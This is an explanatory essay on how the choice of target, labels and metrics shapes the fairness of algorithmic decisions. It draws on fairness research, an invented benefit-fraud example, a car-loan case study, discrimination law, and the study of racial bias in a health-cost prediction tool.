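# How problem framing, labels and metrics shape algorithmic decisions and their fairness

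## How a prediction becomes a decision about a person

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of a computed rule to sort, rank or select people. Banks use such rules to assess loan applications, doctors to choose patients for diabetes screening, judges to decide on bail, and tax agencies to select people for audits. Most of these rules rely on a prediction. A computer program searches records of past cases for patterns that link the facts an institution held about each person to what happened later. From these patterns it produces a *model*, a formula or procedure that turns the facts of a new case into a number. Insurers and lenders were pricing risk this way before the term "machine learning" existed. According to *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022), many of the products that vendors sell to public agencies as artificial intelligence are statistical methods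 that have hardly changed in decades.

Researchers who study the fairness of these systems often start with the finished model and compare its results across groups. By then, people have already decided what to predict, which records to use, and what happens to someone with a high score. Much of that work is called *problem formulation*, which means turning a practical goal into a specific quantity that a model can predict or optimise.

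### From a goal to an investigation

An invented city pays housing benefit and receives 1,000 new applications a month, but has only enough investigators to look closely at about 250 of them. City officials want to reduce fraud, which they define as knowingly giving false information to get money. This goal is already a choice, because the officials could instead have set out to correct every wrong payment, including underpayments. The same investigators would then have spent part of their time finding applicants who were owed money.

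Fraud in this sense is a *construct*, the thing one cares about, which is often not recorded anywhere; the city's database has no column for intent. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, give socioeconomic status, teacher effectiveness and the risk of reoffending as other examples. Measuring a construct means inferring it from observable things, using assumptions that may be wrong. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms in the fairness literature come directly from a mismatch between the construct and its measurement.

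The city's data team therefore uses an outcome it can observe, whether an investigation finds an overpayment of more than $500. This is the *target variable*, the quantity the model has to predict. The *label* is its recorded value for one case, a yes or a no in an old investigation file. Because this label stands in for a construct that nobody recorded, it is a *proxy label*. An honest mistake can also produce a yes, as when an applicant misreads the form or a clerk types in the wrong rent. If people with irregular wages make more honest mistakes than people on a fixed salary, and one ethnic group holds more of the irregular jobs, the gap between label and construct will be wider for that group. A gap that differs between groups is called *label bias*.

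Hiring has the same problem. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) imagines a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are on average poorer and live further from work, this definition counts against them even where they outperform their colleagues in other ways. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of using past salary to measure employee quality, which would carry existing gender and racial pay gaps into the new system. Barocas and colleagues single out the target variable because bias in it is certain to bias the predictions relative to the quality it is meant to measure, while bias in other variables may not.

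Next the team chooses the *features*, the facts about each application that the model may use, such as declared income, household size, postcode and earlier claims. Someone must also decide how to measure each feature, and a careless choice can do harm even when no prediction is involved. Jacobs and Wallach cite a Human Rights Watch report on Universal Credit, the British benefits system that added up a claimant's wages over a rolling one-month period. A worker who received £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and get less benefit as a result.

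Training then fits the model to the old files according to an *objective*, the quantity that designers build a system to maximise or minimise. Here the objective is the average error of the predictions. It could have been dollars recovered, which would favour a different set of applications. The model gives each application a *score*, here a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance of finding an overpayment. A *threshold*, or cut-off, converts the score into a decision, and applications above 0.15 go to an investigator. The threshold is not derived from the data but set at 0.15 because that fills the city's roughly 250 places.

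The last step is choosing what to do about a flag. The same flag could lead to a phone call offering help with the form, or to a frozen payment and a home visit. An honest applicant flagged by mistake would lose ten minutes under the first policy and the month's rent under the second. A caseworker who signs off each decision may be a weaker safeguard than the city hopes. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that people tend to follow a computer's advice, and that some do so to reduce their own responsibility.

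### Counting correct and mistaken flags

To find out how well the system works, the city investigates all 1,000 of one month's applications, whether or not the system flagged them. (Normally it would learn the outcome only for the applications it chose to investigate, a problem known as *selective labels*.) The invented counts are these:

| | Overpayment found | No overpayment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
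| **Flagged** | 70 (correct flags) | 180 (mistaken flags) | 250 |
| **Not flagged** | 30 (missed cases) | 720 (correctly left alone) | 750 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of a group that has the outcome, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. Three other figures describe the mistakes:

- The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the outcome whom the system flags: 180 ÷ 900 = 20%.
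- The *false negative rate* is the share of people with the outcome whom the system misses: 30 ÷ 100 = 30%.
- The share of flags that are right, which statisticians call precision or positive predictive value, is 70 ÷ 250 = 28%.

Most confusion about these figures starts with their different denominators. A city official can truthfully say that the system flags only one in five blameless applicants, while an applicants' lawyer can truthfully say that 72% of the people it flags had no overpayment. Overall accuracy is less helpful than either figure. The system gets 790 of 1,000 cases right, or 79%, but a rule that flagged nobody would be right 90% of the time and find no overpayments. Barocas and colleagues make the same point about a model that always predicts no traffic death.

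The share of correct flags also depends heavily on the base rate. If only 50 of the 1,000 applications contained an overpayment and both error rates stayed the same, the system would flag 35 of those 50 and 190 of the other 950. The share of correct flags would then fall from 28% to about 16%. Differences in base rates between groups are also a reason that fairness measures conflict.

"Positive" can mean different things in different systems, so its meaning should be checked before comparing their error rates. In the city's system it means a flag, so a false positive harms an honest applicant. In a hiring system where it means a person should be hired, a qualified person who gets no offer is a false negative.

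All these counts depend on the label. If 20 of the 70 correct flags turned out to be honest mistakes on the form, then only 50 of the 250 investigations, or 20%, found the fraud that the officials had in mind.

*Calibration* is a property of the scores themselves. A score is calibrated if cases with the same score have the outcome at the same rate. In the strict version, that rate equals the score, so 30% of applications that score 0.3 turn out to contain an overpayment. A score can be calibrated overall but not within groups. If 20% of northern applicants and 40% of southern applicants with a score of 0.3 had overpayments, an investigator would have to interpret that score differently depending on where the applicant lives. Barocas and colleagues warn against treating even a calibrated score as one individual's probability, since it describes everyone who received that score. Calibration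 is also measured against the recorded label, so scores that match recorded overpayments perfectly can still be a poor guide to fraud.

A difference in average scores between groups can therefore have several causes. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, write the measured outcome as the outcome of interest plus a measurement error, and split the gap accordingly:

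gap in average scores = difference in base rates + difference in measurement error + difference in estimation error

The base rates in this formula are those of the construct, which here is fraud. Suppose the model's average score is 7% in the north of the city and 14% in the south. If fraud occurs in 6% of northern and 8% of southern applications, that accounts for 2 points of the 7-point gap. The files record overpayments in 7% of northern and 13% of southern cases because they also include honest mistakes and clerical slips. These add 1 point in the north and 5 in the south, which accounts for another 4 points of the gap. The last point arises because the model's average score matches the recorded rate in the north but exceeds it by 1 point in the south. Better data and a better label could remove 5 of the 7 points, while the remaining 2 come from conditions outside the system. An analyst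 who has only the files sees 7% and 13%, and cannot tell fraud from mistakes unless someone reopens a sample of cases.

### Efficiency and fairness as design goals

An *efficiency-oriented formulation* maximises a total, such as revenue or cases found, regardless of who bears the burden or gets the benefit. The city would use its 250 investigations wherever they will uncover the most overpayments, even if most of the mistaken flags fall in one district. A *fairness-oriented formulation* includes the distribution of burdens and benefits across people or groups in the target, objective or constraints. The city might limit the share of blameless applicants it investigates in any district, or give more weight to a mistaken investigation when the household is very poor.

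*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) quantifies the difference with a simulation of free rides to court. In the United States, a missed court date can lead to arrest and jail, and some people miss theirs because they lack transport. The simulation has 5,000 White and 5,000 Black residents with court dates, a budget of $10,000 and a cost of $5 per mile. The Black residents live further from the courthouse on average, as in Boston, so their rides cost more. Spending the budget to get as many people as possible to court produces 730 extra appearances, with about 30% of the rides going to Black residents. Requiring that half the rides go to Black residents produces 710, a reduction of under 3%, though the size of that reduction depends on distances and prices that the researchers made up. They regard neither allocation as the one correct answer.

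Some designs fall in between. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) has a single parameter that the decision maker uses to set how close to the worst-off a person must be to receive priority. Outside that range, decisions depend on total benefit.

Researchers also disagree about where in this process a fairness goal belongs. Rambachan and colleagues say that much of the computer science literature looks for the most accurate prediction that satisfies a fairness constraint. They prefer to include the concern for equal outcomes in the decision maker's objective, and they cite results in which doing so changes only the rule for acting on a score, not the prediction. The city would keep one model and perhaps change the threshold for some applicants. They also concede an important limit, which is that in many screening decisions nobody has defined the outcome precisely,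 and a data scientist picks one for convenience.

### Why leaving out race or sex does not make a system neutral

Deleting the sensitive column is a common first response to worries about discrimination, but it often fails because other columns usually contain much of the same information. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a bank whose model has no data on skin colour but links one postcode to frequent defaults. If the postcode correlates with racial origin, refusing loans there still harms people of that origin. Features that reveal little on their own can also reveal a sensitive attribute when combined. Barocas and colleagues mention that visits to Pinterest had only a slight correlation with being female, far too weak to identify anyone's sex, but the many such clues in a browsing history can together identify it quite well. Deleting every correlated feature would also remove information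 relevant to the decision. For example, the number of years someone has been programming is useful for judging a candidate for a programming job, but it also reflects who was encouraged to start young.

Deleting the ethnicity column also doesn't change the label. If investigators in the invented city recorded honest mistakes as overpayments more often for one group, a model trained without that column would still learn from those files.

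Removing race and ethnicity from a model can itself cause harm. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues estimated diabetes risk from US health survey data on 18,000 adults, assuming that screening does a patient more good than harm when the risk is above 1.5%. Their model without race and ethnicity gives a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5 a risk of about 1.15%, so the patient would not be screened, although Asian patients with that risk score have diabetes at a rate close to 2%. It gives a 40-year-old White patient with an index of 20.5 a risk of 1.9%, so the patient would be screened, although the actual rate for similar patients is 1.3%. Across the sample, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a test they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of White patients would get one that could be expected to do them more harm than good. The model that includes race and ethnicity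 avoids these systematic errors. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) report in *Algorithmic Fairness* that including race could likewise improve both equity and efficiency in college admissions.

These results are strong evidence against blinding as a general rule, but weaker evidence for adding race to the city's model. The diabetes survey included laboratory data, so its label is probably close to what it is meant to measure. The city's label mixes fraud with mistakes, and a model given each applicant's ethnicity could reproduce that mixture more closely. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also accept that there may be good reasons to keep race out of medical diagnosis, such as guarding against the belief that racial differences are biological destiny.

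### Different treatment and unequal effect

Discrimination law has two concepts that roughly match these problems. If the city investigates an applicant because of her ethnicity, it treats her differently because of a protected trait. American lawyers call this *disparate treatment* and European lawyers call it *direct discrimination*. If the city investigates everyone whose income varies from month to month, and most of those people belong to one ethnic group, its neutral rule burdens that group more. This is *disparate impact* in the United States and *indirect discrimination* in Europe, and it does not require intent.

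A practice can be lawful even if it affects groups unequally. EU law permits such a practice if it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. In US employment law, as Barocas and colleagues describe it, the worker must first show a sufficient difference in selection rates. Under a rough official guideline, the difference is sufficient if one group's rate is below four-fifths of the other's. Hiring 20% of one group and 30% of another would meet this threshold, since the first rate is two-thirds of the second. The employer may then show that the practice is job-related and a business necessity. The worker can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the employer as well. Legal scholars disagree about how well this process works for predictive models. Some think an employer can meet the necessity test too easily, by showing that the model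 predicts a target that sounds job-related, which makes the choice of target a legal question as well as a technical one.

Trying to avoid disparate impact can lead to a claim of disparate treatment. The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, discarded a promotion exam because Black firefighters had passed at a lower rate than White ones, and it feared a disparate-impact suit. White and Hispanic firefighters who would have qualified for promotion sued, and the Supreme Court agreed that the department had engaged in disparate treatment. A city that set different thresholds for different ethnic groups would have to consider the same objection.

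United States law on unequal effects is changing quickly. An executive order of April 2025, as the Department of Education (2026) summarises it, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability in all contexts. That December, the Department of Justice (2025) removed such liability from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers programmes with federal funding and so could cover a city's benefits office. The federal health department did the same on 24 July 2026, with immediate effect, according to LeadingAge (2026), an association of care providers. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that a school policy that disproportionately harms one group of students no longer counts as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional.

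Employment is different because Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute itself in 1991. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the disparate-impact provisions still protect workers against unfair screening by AI. That protection may be at risk, because Law360's *Employment Authority* reports that a case on disparate-impact liability is headed to the Supreme Court and could affect employment law.

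## Turning a goal into something a model can predict

In the invented city, the data team moved from fraud to overpayments above $500 in a single step. In a real company, that step can take months, and the question may change several times along the way. Few researchers have observed this process. The most detailed account is *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019), which concerns car loans.

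### How one company changed its question

One of the two researchers spent six months of 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company, which they call DataVector. The fieldwork produced more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of notes. The project they describe was for CarCorp, a subsidiary that collects the details of people who want a car loan but have poor credit or a short credit history. Car dealers pay CarCorp for these details, known as leads, and contact the would-be borrowers.

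CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve the quality of its leads so that dealers would keep buying them. Some colleagues judged quality by the person's salary, others by whether the dealer had the right car in stock. The business team eventually agreed that a good lead was someone the dealer would finance. Because each dealer had its own approval process, the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to finance them.

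The teams dropped this target after the data scientists looked at the records. CarCorp had processed close to two million leads in 2017 alone, but dealers had little reason to tell it whom they had approved, and few did. The data scientists said matching was impossible without this information and advised the business team to start collecting it. Meanwhile, both teams looked for something they could predict with the records they already had.

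They turned to credit scores, which weigh heavily in dealers' decisions. US law barred CarCorp from obtaining exact scores without each person's consent, but it had approximate ranges for about a tenth of its leads, and a model might predict the rest. The ranges came from different suppliers and overlapped. For example, one supplier used 476–525 and another used 451–500. The business analysts then proposed simplifying the task to two classes, above 500 and below, because market research and industry lore suggested that approval became much more likely above 500. This change redefined a good lead as a person with a credit score over 500.

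The shortcut didn't save the project. Too many records fell in the 476–525 range, which could belong to either class, and the models separated these people only slightly better than chance at best. Adding free tax data by zip code made no difference. The team considered buying data from the credit bureau Experian, but couldn't tell whether it would help without paying for it first. They decided against it, and the project stopped two months later.

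The two targets would have treated borrowers differently. With matching, almost everyone had some chance of reaching a dealer, but the model would have copied the dealers' past preferences, including any prejudice. With the cut-off, people below 500 might never have reached a dealer, even if dealers had financed similar people before, but dealers would have received some applicants above 500 like those they used to pass over. Passi and Barocas do not think either version is clearly fairer, because that depends on whether widening access to loans matters more than reducing dealers' bias.

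Nobody on the project debated this. The teams gave up on dealer decisions because the records were scarce, adopted a cutoff of 500 because it simplified the classes, and did without the Experian data because its value was uncertain. The project ended before it could affect any borrower. It is a single case, but Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in other projects at the company.

Interviews with 15 data scientists in education and healthcare suggest that the habit is more widespread (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025, *Measurement as Bricolage*). Several had a fixed minimum for predictive performance, and one would continue with a project only if the model's AUC reached 0.7. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a random case with the outcome a higher score than a random case without it, so guessing gets 0.5.) They were more flexible about how well the target matched the construct,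 and often accepted a weaker match if it saved money or the stakes seemed low.

One participant, who was predicting complications of diabetes, switched the target from heart disease to kidney disease because heart disease was hard to predict. Kidney disease was easier, but the features included kidney measurements closely related to the definition of the outcome, so the model may have learned little that was new. Another participant built a model that predicted the results of coeliac disease tests with good accuracy, then abandoned it because the clinic wanted to use it on everyone and doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill. The model's accuracy on those patients could not show how well it would work on other people.

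### Three ways a target can create disparity

Suppose an employer wants personable sales staff. It cannot easily measure how personable applicants are, so it predicts each applicant's sales figures instead. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, whose argument Passi and Barocas summarise, identify three ways such a choice can produce unequal results.

The quality an employer chooses to predict may be more common in one group than in another. If applicants from one ethnic group have had fewer chances to gain sales experience, their predicted sales will be lower on average even if every record is correct. Such a target can be lawful unless the employer chose it as a cover for discriminating by race or sex, or passed over a less discriminatory alternative.

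Records of the target may also be less accurate for some groups, which is the label bias described earlier. Arrests, for example, are a racially biased record of crime. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives a hiring example in which an employer might judge tutors by client ratings, although students' ratings of their teachers are notoriously biased. Testing the model will not expose this bias, because the test data contain the same ratings.

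Finally, the available features may predict the target better for one group than for another. An employer whose data mostly describe previous sales jobs knows little about applicants returning from years of childcare and will make more mistakes about them.

These problems need different remedies. More informative features can help when a target is hard to predict for some applicants, but they will not correct biased ratings. Better ratings will not remove a real difference in sales experience, so in that case the employer has to compare targets.

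University financial aid shows how much can depend on the objective even when the data are good. Some American universities practise *financial-aid leveraging*, predicting how much each applicant is willing to pay and how large a discount would win that applicant from a competitor. Passi and Barocas quote this example from a 2005 article in *The Atlantic*. A $20,000 scholarship could cover one poor student's full tuition. Split into four $5,000 awards, it could attract four richer students who each pay the remaining $15,000, bringing in $60,000 a year, or $240,000 over four years. According to press reports from 2013 and 2014 that they cite, such strategies shifted aid from poorer applicants to equally qualified wealthier ones.

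A more accurate model would only make this system better at finding students who can pay. One critic suggests a fairness-oriented goal instead, the most diverse student body that still reaches a minimum graduation rate after five years.

### Who is at risk and who would benefit

The universities in this example are predicting how people will respond to an offer. Many public programmes instead predict who is heading for a bad outcome, and assume that those are the people to help. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, separate the two questions. For a bad outcome such as losing a benefit, they can be written like this:

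risk = chance of the outcome without help

benefit = chance of the outcome without help − chance of the outcome with help

Imagine that households in the invented city lose their housing benefit if they miss a yearly renewal deadline. Caseworkers have time to phone 100 households and help them with the form. There are three groups of 100:

| Group | Miss the deadline without help | Miss it with help | Lapses prevented |
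|---|---|---|---|
| Have lost contact with the office | 80 | 75 | 5 |
| Find the form confusing | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Usually renew on time | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Ranking by risk sends all the help to the households that have lost contact and prevents 5 lapses, while ranking by benefit sends it to those that find the form confusing and prevents 25. A more accurate prediction of risk would not change this, because the city would still rank households by the wrong quantity.

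Past help can distort the risk figures too. If caseworkers had always phoned the confused households, the files would show only 25 missed deadlines per 100. A model trained on those files would rate these households almost as safe as the ones that usually renew on time, and the city might stop the calls that kept the number down. Wang and colleagues cite a real case in which a model rated patients with asthma as less likely to return to hospital. Hospitals had been sending them to intensive care, where better treatment lowered their risk.

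In a large field experiment, ranking students by their risk of missing a deadline gave a very different order from ranking them by how much a reminder would help. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analysed trials with more than 53,000 students at the City University of New York, some of whom received texts and emails reminding them to renew their applications for federal financial aid. The reminders raised the share who applied by the priority deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017, and from 38% to 50% in 2018. The researchers then estimated the effect of reminding only some students. Reminding those least likely to apply did very poorly, reminding those most likely to apply did well, and starting with students in the middle did best. For one of the two years, they estimated that reminding the best-chosen half would have achieved about 75% of the gain from reminding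 everyone. A text message seems to help people who are already close to applying, and it did less for students who were no longer enrolled. The trial measured only whether students met a non-binding deadline, so it does not show who gained most in money or education.

Benefit is much harder to estimate than risk. Nobody can observe the same student both with and without a reminder, so researchers must either run an experiment or assume that past decisions about whom to help were as good as random among people with the same recorded facts. Athey and colleagues found that direct estimates of benefit were noisy even with a large amount of data. A simple model that started from each student's predicted chance of applying did better.

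Sometimes a prediction is enough to make a decision. In a 2015 paper, Jon Kleinberg and co-authors gave the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The umbrella has no effect on the rain and is obviously useful when it rains, so you only need a forecast to decide. Liu and colleagues think a prediction could be nearly enough for a Los Angeles programme that offers cash to people at risk of homelessness, provided the cash works very well for nearly everyone.

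Officials may also have moral reasons to rank by risk. If the households that have lost contact are the poorest in the city, officials may decide to help them first and accept 20 more lapses elsewhere. They should state this reason and ask whether a home visit would work better than a phone call, since the benefit figures apply only to the help on offer.

Ranking by benefit can also produce disparities. Liu and colleagues studied supervised release in Cook County, Illinois, where defendants awaiting trial could go home under electronic monitoring. They estimated that monitoring reduced missed court dates more, on average, for White defendants than for Black and Hispanic defendants, so ranking by benefit would tend to shift monitoring towards White defendants. They do not consider the estimates strong enough to recommend a policy. A designer would still have to decide whether supervision helps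 or burdens defendants before calling either ranking fair.

### Whether to use prediction at all

Wang and colleagues argue that many of these decisions should not rest on individual predictions in the first place. They use the term *predictive optimisation* for systems in which machine learning predicts a person's future and the prediction determines a decision about that person. From 387 articles, reports and web pages they collected 47 examples, and they studied eight in detail, including systems for bail, child protection, hiring and lending. They looked for seven flaws:

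- Good predictions may not lead to good decisions.
- The target may not match the construct.
- The training data may not resemble the people the system is used on.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict.
- Performance differs between groups in ways that a technical fix cannot remove.
- People cannot effectively challenge the result.
- People change their behaviour to get a better score.

They report at least partial evidence of every flaw in all eight systems, though some of it comes from similar systems or from their own reasoning. They conclude that such systems should be presumed illegitimate unless the developer can show how a particular one avoids these problems.

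Wang and colleagues criticise, for example, a proposal in Kleinberg's 2015 paper to use predicted mortality when deciding which older patients should have a hip or knee replacement. Patients who die within a year gain little from the surgery. Replacing the riskiest 10% of patients with lower-risk ones would avoid 10,512 futile operations, but it would postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would not have died within the year, so about 79% of the postponements would be mistakes in that sense. The model also does not estimate how much each patient would gain. In the proposal's favour, other patients would get those operations, and Wang and colleagues accept that their objection is weaker if the proposal applies only to the riskiest 1%.

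The main reply is that the decisions a model replaces may be worse. Human judgment is noisy, costly and often biased, and the person deciding may never have to state a goal. Agencies that use written rules rarely test whether a rule achieves its purpose, and organised groups can get their preferred category added. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these points. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, also concedes that traditional job interviews are not very effective. But he knows of no hiring-software vendor that has let outsiders check whether its product predicts job performance, although vendors advertise their bias audits. One video-interview tool gave a candidate a much higher score after testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background.

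The evidence on predictive tools is mixed. A study cited by Wang and colleagues found that COMPAS, a tool American courts use to predict reoffending, was no more accurate or fair than people with little or no criminal justice expertise. Liu and colleagues report that data-driven advising raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, but that a dropout warning system in Wisconsin schools appeared to have little or no effect. The Georgia trial tested a whole advising programme, so we can't tell from it how much the predictions contributed.

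The seven flaws are a good reason to put the burden of proof on developers, especially when a high score can lead to jail or an investigation. The flaws do not show that a caseworker's judgment would be better, and an agency can find that out only by comparing the two. It should also consider simpler options. Wang and colleagues suggest a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, or public categories like those the United States used for the first COVID-19 vaccines, which people could understand and debate. They accept that a lottery may not suit decisions such as setting bail.

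### Looking for unfairness across the whole design

Designers who do choose prediction can introduce unfairness at any stage, from the choice of target to the way staff use the scores. In *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) call this sequence of choices the pipeline. They recommend tracing an unfair result back to the choice that caused it, changing that choice and testing again. They surveyed fairness research and found that most of it concerned the statistical modelling stage and little of it addressed problem formulation.

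A review of the online lender Upstart illustrates the drawback of looking for a less discriminatory model in only one part of the pipeline. In 2020 Upstart agreed with the civil rights organisation NAACP and the law firm Relman Colfax to have its lending model investigated. The model used information about applicants' education. The investigators found a legally relevant gap in approval rates between Black and White applicants. They then tried different combinations of features and found a less discriminatory model that performed somewhat worse, but the search took so long that Upstart had already updated its model. Black and colleagues think a search across the whole pipeline might have been faster and found a better alternative, though nobody has tested this on Upstart's system.

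They also found that general awareness of the pipeline is not enough. They gave 37 students, all with some training in machine learning, a 45-minute lecture on how design choices cause harm, then asked them to analyse a system in small groups. Many struggled to define the target. In the group studying organ transplants, some described the task as deciding who should receive an organ, and others as predicting who would receive one in a given hospital. A model trained to predict who would receive one reproduces the hospital's existing practice. Students also blamed "biased data" without identifying which choice had caused the harm.

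### Questions to answer before choosing data

Liu and colleagues advise designers to formulate the problem before they look at any data, together with the people who have a stake in the result. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, likewise propose a set of questions to make teams document whether a predictive task is legitimate. Written answers also make it harder for a target to drift unnoticed, as it did at CarCorp. A designer should be able to answer at least these:

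1. What should change in people's lives if the system works, and who chose that goal?
2. What will happen to someone with a high score, and will that person experience it as help or as a burden?
3. Does that action work about equally well for everyone at high risk? If not, what evidence is there about who benefits?
4. How do people make this decision now, how often are they wrong, and would a simple rule, a lottery or more funding do better?
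5. What would the ideal target be if every outcome were on record, and what will any realistic substitute leave out, and for which groups?
6. Which other targets would serve the goal about as well, and who would be selected under each?
7. How can a person find out why the system selected them and get a mistake corrected?
8. How poor a match between target and goal would be enough to stop the project, even if the predictions were accurate?
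9. Who may change the target later, and who must review these answers when that happens?

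## Choosing the outcome to predict: health costs or health needs

Many American health systems run *high-risk care management* programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses extra primary care appointments and help from a dedicated team of nurses. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to choose the patients. The health systems assume that patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, so they look for the people who will be sickest. Insurance records don't include a measure of health needs, but they record spending in detail, so developers commonly predict future spending instead.

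Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of this substitution in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers had unusual access to the inputs, target and scores of one of the most widely used tools, and could link them to the patients' medical records.

### The same score, different levels of illness

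The data covered primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The software used a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs for the current year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. It asked the doctors of patients above the 55th percentile to consider enrolling them.

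The scores were well calibrated for cost but not for illness. At the median score, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. At the 97th percentile, however, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients than among White patients with the same score.

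The reason was a difference in spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year on average. The difference was still $1,144 when the researchers compared patients with the same specific conditions. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to reach the same predicted cost. A more accurate model would not have helped, because even perfect cost predictions would reproduce this difference.

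Black patients in the sample were much sicker than white patients, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions against 1.2. They also cost more overall, $8,442 a year against $7,540, and their average score was slightly higher. By a rough calculation, their extra illness added about $2,700 to average costs, and lower spending at each level of illness reduced them by $1,800, leaving a difference of $900. An auditor who looked only at average costs and scores would have missed the problem, and might have concluded that the software slightly favoured Black patients.

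Everyone in the sample was insured, so lack of insurance cannot explain the lower spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other barriers, such as transport, childcare and jobs that leave little time for appointments. They also point to discrimination and mistrust between patients and doctors. In one trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more preventive care. Obermeyer and colleagues' own study does not establish how much each of these factors contributed.

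### Predicting illness instead of cost

To find out how much depended on the label, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's own data. The models had the same features, again without race, and differed only in what they predicted. One predicted total costs, one predicted *avoidable costs* from emergency visits and hospital stays, and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The researchers trained each model on two-thirds of the data and used it to rank the rest. These were the results for the top 3% under each model:

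| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Total costs** | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| **Avoidable costs** | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| **Chronic conditions** | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the top group, from 14.1% to 26.7%. The top group's share of total costs fell from 16.5% to 12.1%, which is a loss if the aim is to find the most expensive patients. But care management doesn't generally reduce total costs. It works mainly by preventing emergencies, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. The fairer list therefore loses little efficiency when the goal is to reduce avoidable costs, which the programme can do. The illness model's top group accounted for 18.2% of those costs,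 almost as much as the total-cost model's 18.7%.

The study did not test whether patients chosen by illness benefit more from the programme. Changing the label from cost to illness brings the target closer to need, but a hospital would still assume that patients with greater need benefit more.

The study's best-known result comes from a separate simulation. Obermeyer and colleagues started with the patients the live software placed above the 97th percentile, 17.7% of whom were Black. They compared White patients just above the cut-off with Black patients just below it, and swapped the two whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They continued until the patients at the margin were equally ill, which raised the Black share of the selected group to 46.5%.

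This figure measures how far the live software was from treating equally ill patients equally at the cut-off, and does not predict what a new label would achieve. The simulation used race to decide whom to swap, and it used the conditions patients actually had in the year the software was predicting. The retrained models had neither piece of information. Readers can easily confuse the two results because the study's abstract gives only the 17.7% and 46.5%, and describes them as shares of patients receiving extra help. The starting points also differ, because 17.7% comes from the live software and 14.1% from a new cost model tested on a third of the hospital's data.

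### What doctors' judgement changed

Doctors could have corrected the scores, since they saw information from each referred patient's records before deciding on enrolment. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The researchers calculated that choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference they could not distinguish from chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health overall, regardless of the original score, would have given 29.2%.

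The doctors did not find sicker patients either. The patients enrolled had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions, about the same as the 3.4% expected if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random. Choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have captured 6.4%. These simulations leave out factors that affected real enrolment, such as which clinic patients used or whether they lived in a nursing home, so they do not isolate the effect of doctors' judgement. They are still a reason not to rely on doctors' review to correct for a poor label.

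### What developers and regulators did next

Obermeyer and colleagues took their findings to the developer, which repeated the analysis on a national dataset of nearly 3.7 million commercially insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores, which makes it unlikely that the original problem was limited to one hospital. The researchers and the developer then tried a label that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. One would expect some improvement on this test, because the new label included health and the test counted illnesses.

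Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, reran the comparison of labels on a synthetic dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues had released in place of the confidential records. Using simple linear models, they found that the choice of label changed the Black share of the top 3% by more than 10 percentage points, while the share of each health or cost outcome that this group accounted for changed by less than 5 points. This is evidence that the result does not depend on one modelling method, but because the synthetic data imitate the original patients, it is only weak evidence that the result holds at other hospitals.

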